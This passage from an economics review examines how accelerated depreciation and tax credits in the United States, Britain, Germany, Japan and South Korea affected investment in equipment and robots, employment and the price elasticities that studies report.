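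Routine jobs fell by 6 percent when the limit rose at the start of the three-year period. When it rose later in the period, any change in routine jobs was too small to detect, which suggests that firms cut these jobs only after a delay. In the published version, the delay is up to two years. Skilled jobs rose by about 3.4 percent soon after the limit increased. The number of drivers, janitors and similar workers did not clearly change, and neither did total employment. A workplace with the sample's average staff of 20 routine and 39 skilled workers would have lost a little over one routine job and gained a little over one skilled job. Total payroll rose by about 2.4 percent at first, then fell to about 2 percent below that of the comparison group.

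The evidence for routine losses is stronger than the evidence for skilled gains. About half of the skilled gain reflects falling skilled employment at ineligible workplaces in the same states, rather than growth at eligible ones. Part of the gain may also be a recovery, because skilled employment fell by 5.2 percent between 2000 and 2003 in the states that later raised their limits, compared with 1.1 percent in the others. Routine employment had moved similarly in both groups of states. The routine loss still looks large for a tax saving of $2,300, which is less than a tenth of a routine worker's yearly pay. Tuzel and Zhang warn against applying their estimates to larger tax changes.

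A household survey supports the finding on routine jobs. *Government Investment Stimulus and Household Balance Sheet Externalities* (Bhardwaj and Mukherjee, 2025) compares workers in the same state and year using Census Bureau interviews from 1996 to 2013. A $100,000 increase in a state's limit made routine workers 0.57 percentage points more likely than other workers to lose their jobs over the next three years. The average layoff rate was 6.3 percent. Few workers moved between routine and other occupations, and enrollment in training did not rise. The study uses the same state limits as Tuzel and Zhang, so any bias in how states chose those limits would affect both studies. But it uses data from workers instead of employers, and it shows that firms laid people off and did not just leave vacancies unfilled.

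The elasticity relates the investment response to the tax saving as a share of a computer's after-tax cost. At the 7 percent discount rate used for the other cases, the state deduction saves 0.67 cents per dollar of computers. With a federal tax rate of 35 percent, a dollar of computers costs about 60 cents after tax, so the price falls by about 1.1 percent. The number of computers firms own rises by 1.5 percent for each 1 percent cut in price. If firms replace a computer every four years, they buy about a quarter of their stock each year, so the price elasticity of purchases is about 6. The firms that benefited probably responded more than this, because the average includes small workplaces that were already below the old limit and gained nothing.

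### Investment, pay and employment in manufacturing

Ohrn (2019), in the final version of *The Effect of Tax Incentives on U.S. Manufacturing*, studied Section 179 and bonus depreciation together. States also choose whether to follow the federal bonus, and only 16 to 20 followed it at least in part in any given year. Ohrn used Census Bureau data on 21 manufacturing industries in each state from 1997 to 2013. He compared the same industry across states in the same year, so a shock to a whole industry, such as new import competition, could explain the results only if it hit some states harder than others.

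The two tax breaks overlap. A firm applies Section 179 first, then takes the bonus on whatever cost remains, so each break is worth less when the other is generous. Ohrn's estimates, in percent, are

effect on investment = 18b + 2.06L − 4.2bL

where b is the state's bonus rate (1 for full expensing) and L is its Section 179 limit in units of $100,000. In a state with no Section 179 deduction, full expensing raises investment by 18 percent. With no bonus, a limit of $500,000 raises it by about 10 percent. The bonus mattered most in industries with high investment per factory and Section 179 in industries with low investment per factory, as the rules would lead one to expect.

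The formula's linear form probably fails at high limits. For a state that had both full expensing and a $500,000 limit in 2011, it predicts a gain of about 7 percent, less than the 10 percent for a state with the limit alone, yet an extra tax break should not reduce investment. The 18 percent figure also describes a combination that hardly existed after 2002, since the states that refused the higher Section 179 limits did not adopt bonus depreciation either.

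Ohrn calculates that full expensing at the state level lowers the price of equipment by 1.88 percent, which gives an elasticity of 9.6, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to 18. The price cut also looks too large. With a state tax rate of 7 percent and deductions worth 88 cents per dollar on the ordinary schedule, immediate deduction saves 0.84 cents per dollar, not the 1.09 cents that Ohrn used, which would put the elasticity above 12. For Section 179, Ohrn first gets an elasticity of 1.1, then scales it up to 8.6 because only about 13 percent of the industry groups invest, per factory, within any $100,000 band below the $500,000 limit. This correction is rough, since factories in the same group invest very different amounts.

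Some of the response is investment that firms moved between states. Ohrn's elasticity of 9.6 is higher than the 7.2 that Zwick and Mahon found for individual firms, whose totals do not change when they shift spending between states. If relocation were the only reason for the gap, it would account for about a quarter of the response. Ohrn puts the share at about a third because he divides the gap by the smaller elasticity. States with high corporate tax rates, where the deductions are worth most, did not respond more strongly, which also points to relocation. Relocated investment benefits the state that attracts it as much as new investment would, but it does not add to the national total.

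State bonus depreciation had no detectable effect on factory employment or output, but the margin of error allows for anything from a 5 percent fall in employment to a gain of nearly 6 percent from a full state bonus. Pay per worker rose by about 1.9 percent with full expensing, a marginally significant result that may reflect longer hours. Section 179 changed neither pay nor employment.

### Why the factory study found more production jobs

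Curtis and colleagues, by contrast, found large job gains at the factories that the federal bonus favored most. The table shows how the three studies differ.

| | Tuzel and Zhang | Ohrn | Curtis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Small workplaces in most industries | Manufacturing industries by state | Individual factories |
| Comparison | States and eligible workplaces | States | Factories with slow and fast write-offs |
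| Investment measured | Computers | All capital spending | All capital spending |
| Time allowed for jobs to change | Up to three years | Same year | Up to ten years |
| Workers | Routine, skilled, other | All | Production, other |
| Change in jobs | Routine −6%, skilled about +3.4% | None detected | Production +11.5%, other +8.1% |

The categories of routine workers and production workers only partly overlap. A factory's production workers include assemblers, whose work is routine, but also maintenance staff and others who solve problems on the floor. Many of its other employees, such as payroll clerks and secretaries, also do routine work. A factory that buys machines and accounting software could hire more operators and need fewer clerks, which would fit the finding by Curtis and colleagues that equipment replaced some workers outside production. This could be tested directly with the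 occupation data, but Tuzel and Zhang's estimates pool factories with offices and shops, so they do not show whether the losses were among assemblers or tellers.

The type of equipment probably matters as well. Curtis and colleagues used factories with short-lived equipment, such as computers, as their comparison group, so their estimates mainly reflect heavier machinery that needs operators. Tuzel and Zhang measured computers, which can do much of what a teller or clerk does. Their theoretical model shows how the same tax break can have opposite effects. Suppose that 1 percent more skilled labor raises output by α percent, and that 1 percent more routine work, done by people or machines, raises it by β percent. Cheaper machines reduce routine jobs only if

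β / (1 − α) < μ

where μ measures how easily machines replace routine workers and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − μ). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.3, μ must exceed 0.6, which means an elasticity of substitution above 2.5. Below that, the scale effect is stronger and the firm hires more routine workers. Curtis and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −0.44 between capital and production workers, far below that level. None of the three studies links the particular machines a workplace bought to the occupations it cut, so they leave the role of equipment type as a plausible explanation and not a finding.

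The role of firm size is harder to assess. Section 179 reaches small firms, while large factories account for much of manufacturing investment. Ohrn tested how the investment response varies with the amount each factory invests, but did not run the same test for jobs. These studies do not show whether small firms automate differently from large ones when they buy the same machine.

Studies may disagree about total jobs partly because they cover different lengths of time. In Ohrn's 2017 version, employment and output did not respond immediately to a state bonus of 50 percent, but five years later employment was 3.85 percent higher and output 5.25 percent higher. A three-year study would miss much of such a rise. But the county evidence suggests different timing, since Garrett and colleagues found that nearly all the new jobs appeared between 2002 and 2005. Tuzel and Zhang's estimates end after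 three years, so they cannot show whether firms later rehired routine workers or cut more of them.

Ohrn's results do limit how strongly jobs can respond to equipment prices alone, at least at first. In the factory study, employment rose by 9.5 percent for a price difference of perhaps 0.7 percent. If factories responded as strongly to a state bonus, full expensing would raise their employment by about 25 percent, far outside Ohrn's margin of error. The county estimate of 2.5 percent more jobs for each 1 percent cut in price would imply a gain of just under 5 percent, which is within that margin.

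## Capital allowances in Britain and special depreciation in Germany

Between 2008 and 2019 the British government changed the limit on its main write-off for equipment six times. Each change made machines cheaper for some firms and not for others, so researchers could measure the response several times. Their estimates of the price elasticity range from below 1 to about 9.

### Firms that became small in 2004

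Until 2008, a British company normally deducted 25 percent of the remaining cost of its machinery each year. Small and medium-sized companies could deduct 40 percent in the year of purchase, known as the first-year allowance. A company qualified if it stayed below two of three limits, on turnover, assets and number of employees. In December 2003 the British government adopted higher limits that the European Commission had recommended that year, raising the turnover limit from £11.2 million to £22.8 million. Companies with turnover between these figures gained the allowance for reasons unrelated to their own prospects or to a recession.

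Maffini, Xing and Devereux (2019), in *The Impact of Investment Incentives*, used confidential tax returns to compare these companies with larger ones that never qualified. A 2016 draft of the paper covers 906 newly eligible companies and 2,567 larger ones. The average investment rate, meaning yearly spending on plant and machinery as a share of fixed assets, rose from 16.9 to 19.2 percent among the newly eligible companies and from 20.3 to 20.5 percent among the others. The newly eligible companies' rate therefore rose by 2.1 percentage points more, which amounts to about 11 percent more investment. The published estimates are 2.1 to 2.5 points.

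The allowance cut the after-tax price of a machine by only about 1.3 percent at the 30 percent tax rate of the time. In the draft, the elasticity is 8.7 with a 7 percent discount rate and 4.6 with a 20 percent discount rate.

Because the change was permanent, companies had no reason to rush purchases before a deadline. The effect was larger when the researchers extended the data to 2009. They also tested whether extra cash explained the rise in investment. Large British companies pay corporation tax in instalments during the year, while smaller ones pay nine months after the year ends. The companies that paid later raised their investment before the allowance had saved them any money, which suggests that the lower price was the cause. Zwick and Mahon, by contrast, found the strongest response among American firms short of cash.

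The comparison has two weaknesses. The study sorted companies by their turnover after the reform as well as before it, so the newly eligible group includes companies that were shrinking. Controlling for growth in turnover raised the estimate slightly. The same size limits applied to a more generous tax credit for research, which may have encouraged some companies to spend more.

### The Annual Investment Allowance

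In 2008 the Annual Investment Allowance replaced the first-year allowance. It lets a business of any size deduct the full cost of equipment up to a yearly limit. The limit does not shrink for businesses that buy a lot of equipment, as it does under Section 179 in the United States. It began at £50,000, fell to £25,000 in 2012, reached £500,000 in 2014 and has been £1 million since 2019.

*Evaluation of the Annual Investment Allowance* (2024), commissioned by the British tax authority, HMRC, studied the increase in the allowance's limit from £250,000 to £500,000 in April 2014. The evaluators predicted how much each company would have invested that year, then compared about 14,000 companies predicted to invest between the two limits with companies predicted to invest £500,000 to £1.5 million. Over the next two years, the affected companies invested 5 percent more than the others. A separate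 estimate, based on how many companies clustered at the limit, was 4 percent. The midpoint of the two estimates amounts to £186 million of extra investment a year.

Immediate deduction cut the price of the affected equipment by just under 6 percent, so the elasticity is 0.8. Even this may be too high, because the evaluators could not distinguish the effect from zero once they allowed for changes in investment during the year before the limit rose. But some companies must have invested more or less than predicted, and such errors would make a real effect look smaller.

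A second study of the same allowance found a response more than ten times as large. In *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?*, DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues (2024) calculated each firm's average investment in 2005 and 2006, before the government announced the allowance. They counted a firm as affected in any year when the allowance's limit exceeded that average. Between 2007 and 2013, affected firms raised total investment by 62 percent relative to the others.

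| Change | Price cut | Rise in investment | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year allowance, 2004 (Maffini and colleagues) | about 1.3% | 11% | 8.7 |
| Annual Investment Allowance, 2014 (HMRC) | just under 6% | 4 to 5% | 0.8 |
| Annual Investment Allowance, 2008 to 2013 (DeStefano and colleagues) | about 7% | 62% | about 9 |

Firms buy machinery in bursts, which may explain part of the gap between the last two rows. A firm that happened to buy little in 2005 and 2006 was more likely to count as affected, and its spending would have recovered without any tax change. However, spending by affected and unaffected firms moved in parallel before each increase in the limit. Still, a 62 percent rise is hard to reconcile with what firms told HMRC's interviewers, and HMRC's comparison of companies of similar size around a single change is the more careful of the two. The 2004 result is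 hard to explain by price alone, since the price cut was less than a quarter as large as that of 2014 but produced more than twice the response. Managers may be more likely to notice that their firm has become eligible for a new allowance than that the limit on an old one has risen.

### The super-deduction, full expensing and the 2026 changes

In March 2021 the British government announced that the main corporation tax rate would rise from 19 to 25 percent in April 2023. This gave companies a reason to delay buying machines, because a deduction would save them more at the higher rate. To offset this, the government let companies deduct 130 percent of the cost of new plant and machinery bought between April 2021 and March 2023. At a 19 percent tax rate, this "super-deduction" saved 24.7 pence per pound spent, about as much as an ordinary full deduction would save at 25 percent.

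The super-deduction lowered the after-tax price to about 0.93. With the tax rate held at 19 percent, this was a cut of 7 percent for companies that could already deduct everything under the Annual Investment Allowance, and of about 12 percent for spending above its limit.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's official forecasts, first assumed that the measure would raise business investment by 10 percent at its peak, but halved that figure in 2022. The OBR's *The impact of corporation tax changes on business investment* (2023) cites a later survey that suggested a rise of at least 2 to 3 percent for a typical firm. Dividing that by the price cut gives an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.4. This understates how much machinery investment responded, because business investment includes buildings and other assets that did not qualify. The OBR argues that the measure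 worked as intended because investment did not fall in those two years, despite the pandemic and the energy crisis. That is weak evidence, because nobody knows what investment would have been without the measure.

Full expensing replaced the super-deduction in April 2023, at first for three years. The Institute for Fiscal Studies objected in *Full expensing and the corporation tax base* (2023) that a temporary measure would mainly change when firms invested rather than how much. The government made full expensing permanent in November 2023. The Office for Budget Responsibility then lowered its investment forecast by £11 billion for the early years, because firms no longer had to invest before a deadline, and raised it by £25 billion for the later years.

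Full expensing cuts the cost of machinery by about 7 percent on a company's spending above £1 million. The OBR expects it to raise Britain's capital stock by only 0.5 percent in the long run, partly because the Annual Investment Allowance already covered the first £1 million and much of the capital stock is buildings. These figures are forecasts, not measurements of what companies did.

Two British tax changes in 2026 have opposite effects on the cost of equipment. According to the government's policy paper *Capital allowances* (2025), businesses can deduct 40 percent of the cost of new equipment in the first year from January 2026 where full expensing is unavailable. This mainly helps firms that lease out equipment and businesses that are not companies. In April 2026, the ordinary yearly deduction fell from 18 to 14 percent of the remaining cost. For a leasing company paying 25 percent tax,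 the two changes together lower the after-tax cost of a new machine by about 1 percent. The after-tax cost of a second-hand machine that qualifies for no first-year allowance rises by almost 2 percent.

The lower yearly rate also applies to equipment that firms bought years ago, which is why the package raises about £1.5 billion a year by 2027–28. The government expects no significant effect on the economy.

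### How much of the spending firms had already planned

A tax break for investment also goes to firms that would have bought the same machines without it. If a measure raises eligible investment by a proportion g, the share of spending that would have happened anyway is 1/(1 + g). That share is about 96 percent with HMRC's estimated increase of 4 to 5 percent, and 90 percent with the 11 percent that Maffini and colleagues found. When the price cut is small, even a large elasticity lowers this share only slightly.

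HMRC also surveyed businesses about the Annual Investment Allowance. Of those that knew they had claimed it, 78 percent said they would have spent the same without it. Another 19 percent said they would have spent less, though most of those would still have spent at least half as much. In longer interviews, some businesses described the allowance as a "cherry on the cake". Counting each business equally, the survey answers imply that investment would have been 2 to 12 percent lower without the allowance, a range that includes the estimate from tax returns.

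The survey probably overstates the effect across all claimants. Of the claimants whom interviewers contacted, 55 percent did not know they had claimed, often because an accountant had handled it, so the tax break is unlikely to have influenced their spending. The effect was larger for bigger purchases. Among aware businesses that had claimed for £25,000 or more, 31 percent would have spent less without the tax break.

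Evaluators of the super-deduction also had to separate new spending from spending that firms brought forward. HMRC's *Executive Summary* (2025) of research on capital allowances reports answers from businesses that had claimed the super-deduction or planned to.

| Effect on investment | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Any influence | 19% | 29% |
| Brought purchases forward | 12% | 26% |
| Made purchases they had not planned | 9% | 5% |
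| Spent more than planned | 6% | 11% |

Between 71 and 81 percent of businesses reported no influence. Among the reported effects, bringing purchases forward was the most common in both years, and it became much more common as the deadline approached. Some businesses gave more than one answer.

### Special depreciation in eastern Germany

After reunification, Germany let firms that invested in the former East deduct part of the cost early, on top of ordinary depreciation. This "special depreciation" was 50 percent of the cost at first and 40 percent in 1997 and 1998. The economists Sebastian Eichfelder, Martin Jacob and Kerstin Schneider estimate that investment fell by 17 to 20 percent when it ended.

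Combined taxes on company profits were then around 50 percent. If a firm would otherwise have written off a machine in equal parts over ten years, an extra 40 percent deduction cut the machine's price by about 8 percent, which implies an elasticity a little above 2. Firms that would otherwise have used the faster schedules German law allowed gained less, so their elasticity would be higher.

Eichfelder, Jacob and Schneider also concluded that the deduction lowered the quality of investment (*Do tax incentives affect investment quality?*, 2023). When the tax system covers more of a project's cost, firms accept projects with lower returns. If the same holds for automation, the extra machines firms buy because of a tax break would raise productivity less than the machines they would have bought anyway.

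In papers from 2023 and 2025, Eichfelder, Jonas Knaisch and Schneider found that firms' purchases of buildings responded more strongly than their purchases of machinery. Giving every asset the same extra deduction favors the assets that firms write off most slowly, so buildings gain more than machines, and machines more than computers.

### Germany's 2025 package

In July 2025 Germany adopted a package that lets firms write off machinery faster if they buy it between July 2025 and the end of 2027. They may deduct up to 30 percent of a machine's remaining cost each year, but no more than three times the ordinary yearly rate. The package also allows a 75 percent first-year deduction for electric company vehicles and lowers the federal corporate tax rate from 15 to 10 percent in steps between 2028 and 2032. The government estimated that the package would cost about €46 billion through 2029.

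At a combined tax rate of 30 percent, the faster schedule cuts the price of a ten-year machine by about 4.6 percent and that of a five-year machine by less than 1 percent. Based on the British elasticities, purchases of the ten-year machine would rise by about 4 percent using HMRC's estimate and by 40 percent using that of Maffini and colleagues.

Some of any increase in investment will come from firms making purchases earlier than they had planned. The scheme ends just as the tax rate starts to fall, so a deduction taken in 2027 saves more tax than the same deduction taken in 2030. Firms gain nothing from the faster schedule when they buy computers and software, because the German finance ministry has let them write these off within a year since 2021.

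### Computers, software and robots

Like the American studies of bonus depreciation, most of these studies measure equipment as a whole. In HMRC's survey, 63 percent of businesses that claimed capital allowances had bought IT equipment, but they spent an average of only £9,610 on it, compared with £785,280 for buyers of construction plant. Two British studies separate computers and software from other equipment, but neither separates robots.

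Gaggl and Wright, in *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, studied a rule that let small firms deduct the full cost of computers, software and communications equipment immediately between 2000 and 2004. Eligibility depended mostly on having no more than 50 employees, so Gaggl and Wright compared firms just below and just above that size. The eligible firms spent about £71,000 more a year on software and £13,000 more on hardware. They spent no more on other equipment, which suggests that extra cash did not cause the increase.

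The tax saving on that additional £84,000 was only about £2,200, so the lower price alone is unlikely to explain the jump. Part of the jump came from firms buying earlier than they otherwise would have. The gap was widest soon after the rule began, had vanished by 2005, and may then have reversed as firms that had bought early bought less.

The effects on workers resemble those Tuzel and Zhang found in small American workplaces. Hours and earnings fell for clerical and sales staff and rose for managers, professionals and technicians as a group, although managers' own wages barely changed. Manual workers saw little change. Average weekly hours rose by 0.9, so the firms did not cut work overall. Gaggl and Wright could not link their investment data to their worker data, so they inferred the connection because both changed at the same firm size.

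DeStefano and colleagues found that firms affected by the Annual Investment Allowance spent 41 percent more on hardware and 28 percent more on software. The hardware figure is fragile because they estimated it at about 14 percent in an earlier draft. Spending on other plant and machinery, which would include most robots, rose by 73 percent.

The same firms were 16.5 percentage points less likely to use cloud computing (storage and processing power rented over the internet). The allowance made owned servers cheaper but not rented ones, whose fees firms already deduct at once. Affected firms were also 18 points less likely to analyze large data sets and 2.7 points less likely to use AI, which often depends on rented computing power. DeStefano and colleagues estimate that the allowance delayed the spread of AI in Britain by a little over a year.

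The result for cloud computing is better supported than the one for AI. It appears for storage and databases, which are alternatives to a firm's own servers, but not for email or office software. However, it shrinks to 9 points when the researchers allow firms of different sizes to adopt at different speeds. The AI estimate rests on about 30 firms that used machine learning or language-processing software in 2019, too few to estimate the size of the delay with much precision.

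## Japan's 2014 write-off for advanced equipment

The tax studies from the United States, Britain and Germany had no counts of robots. For *Robots on Sale*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) asked Japanese manufacturers which robots they had bought and when, and related the answers to a tax break for advanced equipment that began in January 2014.

### Who could claim what

In its request for the 2014 tax changes, Japan's industry ministry (METI) aimed to raise annual business investment within three years from about 63 trillion yen to about 70 trillion, its level before the 2008 financial crisis. Under the scheme, a firm could deduct the whole cost of a qualifying machine at once or take 5 percent of the cost off its tax bill. The machine had to cost at least 1.6 million yen (about $15,000), be the latest model, and be expected to raise productivity by 1 percent a year over its predecessor.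 Industry associations certified the expected gains in advance, and nobody checked afterwards whether they occurred. The associations had issued about 550,000 certificates by December 2015, according to METI's booklet of case studies.

Large firms had no special deduction for such equipment before the 2014 write-off. Small firms, defined here as companies with stated capital (roughly, the money shareholders have paid in) of 100 million yen or less, had been able to claim one since 1998.

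| Equipment bought | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 20, 2014 | nothing | 30% extra write-off, or 7% credit for the smallest |
| To March 2016 | 100% write-off or 5% credit | 100% write-off or 7% credit (10% for the smallest) |
| April 2016 to March 2017 | 50% write-off or 4% credit | unchanged |
| From April 2017 | nothing | unchanged |

The credit could not exceed 20 percent of a firm's corporate tax bill for the year, according to Japan's National Tax Agency. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, reports that South Korea's robot installations fell 28 percent relative to Japan after South Korea's 2018 tax change. The scheme had just ended for large Japanese firms, which complicates the comparison. Japan's 2026 tax reform proposals would again let firms choose between an immediate write-off and a 7 percent credit for large projects, according to Deloitte.

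The firms in the robot survey typically wrote off a robot over nine years. At a 7 percent discount rate and the national tax rate of about 24 percent, deducting the cost immediately lowered a robot's after-tax price by about 5 percent. But Japanese interest rates were close to zero, and at a 1 percent discount rate the deduction lowered the price by less than 1 percent. The credit lowered it by a little over 6 percent at either rate.

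Orihara and Suzuki (2025), in *Claiming Tax Incentives*, report that write-offs made up 10.4 percent of claims among firms with more than 100 million yen of capital, compared with 78.1 percent among smaller firms. Small firms probably value cash in the first year more than large firms do.

### More robots, and later more workers

In early 2022 a credit-rating agency sent the survey for *Robots on Sale* to 13,000 manufacturers with at least 50 employees. The questionnaire went mainly to accounting departments, which could copy the date, price and number of robots from the fixed-asset register. The 1,681 firms that replied reported 2,695 robot purchases between 2010 and 2021. The median purchase cost 8.8 million yen and the average 21 million.

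Adachi and colleagues related each firm's robot purchases in a year to the share of a machine's cost that the tax rules let the firm write off early. Like Zwick and Mahon, they included a constant for each firm and one for each year. Moving from no special write-off to a full one made a firm 2.5 percentage points more likely to buy a robot (coefficient 0.0252). For the value of robots bought, the coefficient is 0.195. The same change is associated with 2.0 percent more employees and 5.3 percent more sales.

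The researchers then attributed all of the extra sales and employment to robots. They used the tax break as an instrument, meaning something that changes robot purchases but should affect employment only through them. Dividing the coefficient for employment (0.0196) by the one for buying a robot (0.0252) gives 0.78, a difference in logarithms that implies buying a robot more than doubles a firm's workforce. For sales, the same calculation implies an eightfold increase. A machine costing 9 million yen cannot have effects that large, so the tax break must have affected employment in other ways, most obviously through the other advanced machines and software it covered. The 2.0 percent increase in employment may be a fair estimate of the whole scheme's effect, but not of the effect of robots.

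Adachi and colleagues also tracked firms from five years before their first recorded robot to five years after it. Employment and sales rose in the one to three years after the purchase, and the robot buyers they interviewed had planned to move workers to other tasks. However, this comparison does not use the tax change, and a full order book may lead a firm both to buy robots and to hire people. Buyers had not been growing significantly faster beforehand, but the researchers calculated that their check had only an even chance of detecting such a trend.

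### The units of the robot estimate

The results table gives robot value in units of 10 million yen, but the text treats the same figures as logarithms and reports that 10 percent more spending on robots raises employment by 1.0 percent and sales by 2.7 percent. The text is probably right and the table's label wrong. Dividing the coefficient 0.195 by the coefficient 0.0252 gives the size of one additional purchase, about 7.7 units. In units of 10 million yen, that would be 77 million yen, nearly four times the average purchase. If 7.7 is instead the logarithm of an amount in units of 10,000 yen, which the questionnaire used for prices, the purchase cost about 23 million yen, close to the average.

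Even so, the coefficient of 0.195 cannot be read as a percentage change. Most firms buy no robots in most years, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every value before taking logarithms. This makes the coefficient depend on the unit of measurement. If they had measured purchases in single yen, the coefficient would have been about twice as large, because each new purchase would have moved the variable about twice as far. The 2.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of buying does not depend on the unit.

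### Who answered, and who counted as large

Only 12.9 percent of the firms replied. To see whether the others differed, the agency sent a postcard to a random half of the firms that had not yet answered, and then phoned them. The response rate was 14.9 percent in the half that got reminders and 10.8 percent in the other. The number of robots reported was almost the same in both halves, though the margin of error allows for anything from a third fewer to nearly half more among the firms that replied because of the reminders. The test also can't show whether the 85 percent that did not reply even after the reminders were different.

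Using asset registers reduces recall errors, but the questionnaire excluded robots that firms had scrapped, so purchases from 2010 to 2013 are more likely to be missing than later ones. This would not bias the estimate if large and small firms scrapped robots at the same pace, but if large firms did so sooner, part of their apparent surge after 2013 would be due to missing earlier purchases.

A more serious concern is that the scheme changed the rules most for large firms, at a time when large firms may have been recovering faster anyway. The yen fell between 2012 and 2015, which raised the yen value of exporters' foreign earnings, and exporters tend to be large. The year constants remove only what affected all firms equally. Small firms are also an imperfect comparison group because their own write-off rose from 30 to 100 percent on the same day.

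It is also unclear which firms the study treated as large. Its text defines a small firm as one with at most 100 million yen of capital and at most 1,000 employees, but its chart of tax rates divides firms by number of employees alone. A leaflet from MAFF, the agriculture ministry, applies the employee limit only to sole proprietors and companies without stated capital. Nine in ten respondents had fewer than about 300 workers in 2010. If the estimates use the 1,000-employee line, they include only a handful of large firms and treat many firms that gained the tax break in 2014 as having had it all along.

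The study measures the tax break by the write-off rate, although most large firms took the tax credit instead. In April 2016 the write-off rate fell by half, but the credit fell only from 5 to 4 percent.

### What elasticity the scheme implies

The survey data allow a rough estimate of the price elasticity of how often firms buy robots, but not of how much they spend on them. The survey recorded 2,695 purchases over about 18,300 firm-years, so firms bought robots in at most 15 percent of those firm-years. A rise of 2.5 percentage points is therefore an increase of about 17 percent. Dividing this by the 6 percent price cut from the credit gives an elasticity of a little under 3, with a margin of error from about 1 to 4.5. The true figure would be higher if firms often recorded several purchases in one year, and lower if large firms were recovering faster for other reasons.

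Orihara and Suzuki's results also suggest that the tax break raised investment of all kinds. They used a government survey of firms with more than 100 million yen of capital, which records whether each firm claimed the tax break. Only 18.8 percent ever did, although 86 percent had taxable profit. Because firms planning large investments are more likely to claim, Orihara and Suzuki compared industries by how much of their usual equipment was on the government's list. Investment rose by 13.4 percent more in an industry whose equipment was all on the list than in one with none on it. Dividing this by 6.6 percent, their figure for how much the tax break cut the price of equipment, gives an elasticity of 2.

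Their own figure is 7.3 because they attribute the whole response to the firms that claimed as a result of the scheme, whose investment they estimate rose by 48.1 percent. Both figures describe the same extra spending, but the lower one is the right one to compare with the estimates by Zwick and Mahon and by HMRC, which also average over eligible firms that never claimed.

The write-off had the least effect on investment at the firms most likely to claim it. Firms with strong credit ratings or above-average sales were about twice as likely to claim as other firms with the same share of eligible equipment, yet their investment did not detectably rise. Smaller firms and those with weaker ratings were less likely to claim, but those that did increased their investment. Despite the certificates, claimants' productivity did not improve on average, though it did among smaller firms.

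### When robots get cheaper for other reasons

Robot prices also change without any change in tax. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito 2022) uses Japanese robot makers' records of the value and number of robots, by the job they do, from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots became much cheaper and assembly robots less so. Carmakers mainly buy welding robots and electronics firms mainly buy assembly robots, so the price fell further for carmakers. Across 13 industries, a 1 percent lower price was associated with 1.54 percent more robots in use and 0.44 percent more employment. Output rose and product prices appear to have fallen, as expected from the scale effect.

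The employment figure cannot be used to forecast the effect of a tax credit, because a credit makes robots cheaper without making them more capable. If robots make up 1 percent of an industry's costs, which is a generous assumption, making them 1 percent cheaper lowers total costs by 0.01 percent. Customers would then have to buy 44 percent more for each 1 percent cut in price to produce the measured rise in jobs. Adachi and colleagues explain the rise with a model in which the advances that made robots cheaper also let them do new tasks, and those tasks save far more money than the lower price does.

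The same problem probably makes 1.54 too high as a price elasticity of robot use. But the estimate could also be too low, because the recorded price covers only the robot, not the work of fitting it into a production line. If that work did not become cheaper as fast, the full cost of a robot fell by a smaller percentage than the recorded price, and firms responded more strongly to each percent. It is unclear from the study which error is larger.

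The employment result also may not apply to other countries. The researchers compared local labor markets in Japan and found that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2 percent. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had used a similar method in the United States and found that it lowered employment by 1.6 percent.

Exchange rates offer a cleaner test, because a weaker yen makes a Japanese robot cheaper abroad without changing its quality. *Automation Under Constraints* (Ayyagari, Maksimovic and colleagues, 2026) studied how American firms responded when the yen fell between 2012 and 2015, linking imports of robots and other automation machinery to the accounts of listed companies. Financially constrained firms responded twice as strongly as others to the exchange rate and interest rates. The price of the machines mattered 45 to 60 percent more than the cost of borrowing.

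According to Ayyagari and colleagues, firms short of money react most to a price cut because lenders will accept a robot as collateral, but not the intangible investment it requires, such as software and staff training. A constrained firm has to pay for that part in cash, so a change in the price or the interest rate alters its cash bill by a larger proportion than it does for a firm that can borrow freely. Zwick and Mahon found much the same pattern for bonus depreciation. But Ayyagari and colleagues cover only listed companies, which can usually raise money more easily than the small manufacturers that claimed Japan's write-off.

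## South Korea's 2018 cut in its automation tax credit

In 2018 South Korea cut a tax credit for automation equipment that it had offered since 2002, making the equipment more expensive for larger firms. Newspapers called the cut the world's first robot tax. When the government announced it in 2017, Yoon wrote in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* that it might slow automation. South Korea uses robots more intensively than any other country. By 2023 it had about 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to ITIF (2026).

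### What the reform changed

The size of the credit depends on firm size. The table shows the rates and their effect on the after-tax price of a robot, assuming a 24 percent tax rate, a 7 percent discount rate and a write-off in equal parts over five years, the usual period for robots in Korea.

| Firm size | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 | Price until 2017 | Price from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
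| Small | 7% | 7% | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| Large | 3% | 1% | 0.999 | 1.026 |

The price rose by about 2.6 percent for large firms and slightly more for medium ones. Spreading the write-off over ten years instead of five barely changes these figures, because a credit does not depend on when the firm takes its deductions. By this measure, the cut mostly removed a subsidy. Corporate tax had favored robots over wages at medium firms, and after the cut it treated the two alike. Only large firms ended up with a price clearly above 1, where the tax favors wages over robots. Tech Wire Asia's *South Korea first in world to adopt ‘robot tax’* acknowledged that the measure barely counted as a tax.

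Some accounts give the wrong rates. ITIF, for example, reports that the credit for large firms fell from 7 to 3 percent. A cut of that size would have raised the price by more than 5 percent, and using it would halve any elasticity calculated from the reform. ITIF's president gives the correct rates in *Don’t tax the robot — enjoy the windfall* (The Korea Times, 2025).

A firm counts as small if it has yearly sales below roughly 80 to 150 billion won (about $70 million to $140 million), depending on the industry, has assets below 500 billion won, and does not belong to a larger business group. A workshop owned by a conglomerate therefore lost part of its credit, while an independent workshop with the same sales kept all of it.

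The credit covered much more than robots. The part of the official list that Braun reproduces includes design computers, software for managing orders, automatic warehouses, chip-making equipment and high-speed spinning machines. Braun also cites a study of Korean tax returns, *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024), by Dongik Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach. It found that about 5 percent of small firms and almost 25 percent of large ones used the credit, which cut their tax bills by 5 to 15 percent. Among manufacturers, the credit was worth roughly $430 million in 2019, more than all other investment credits combined.

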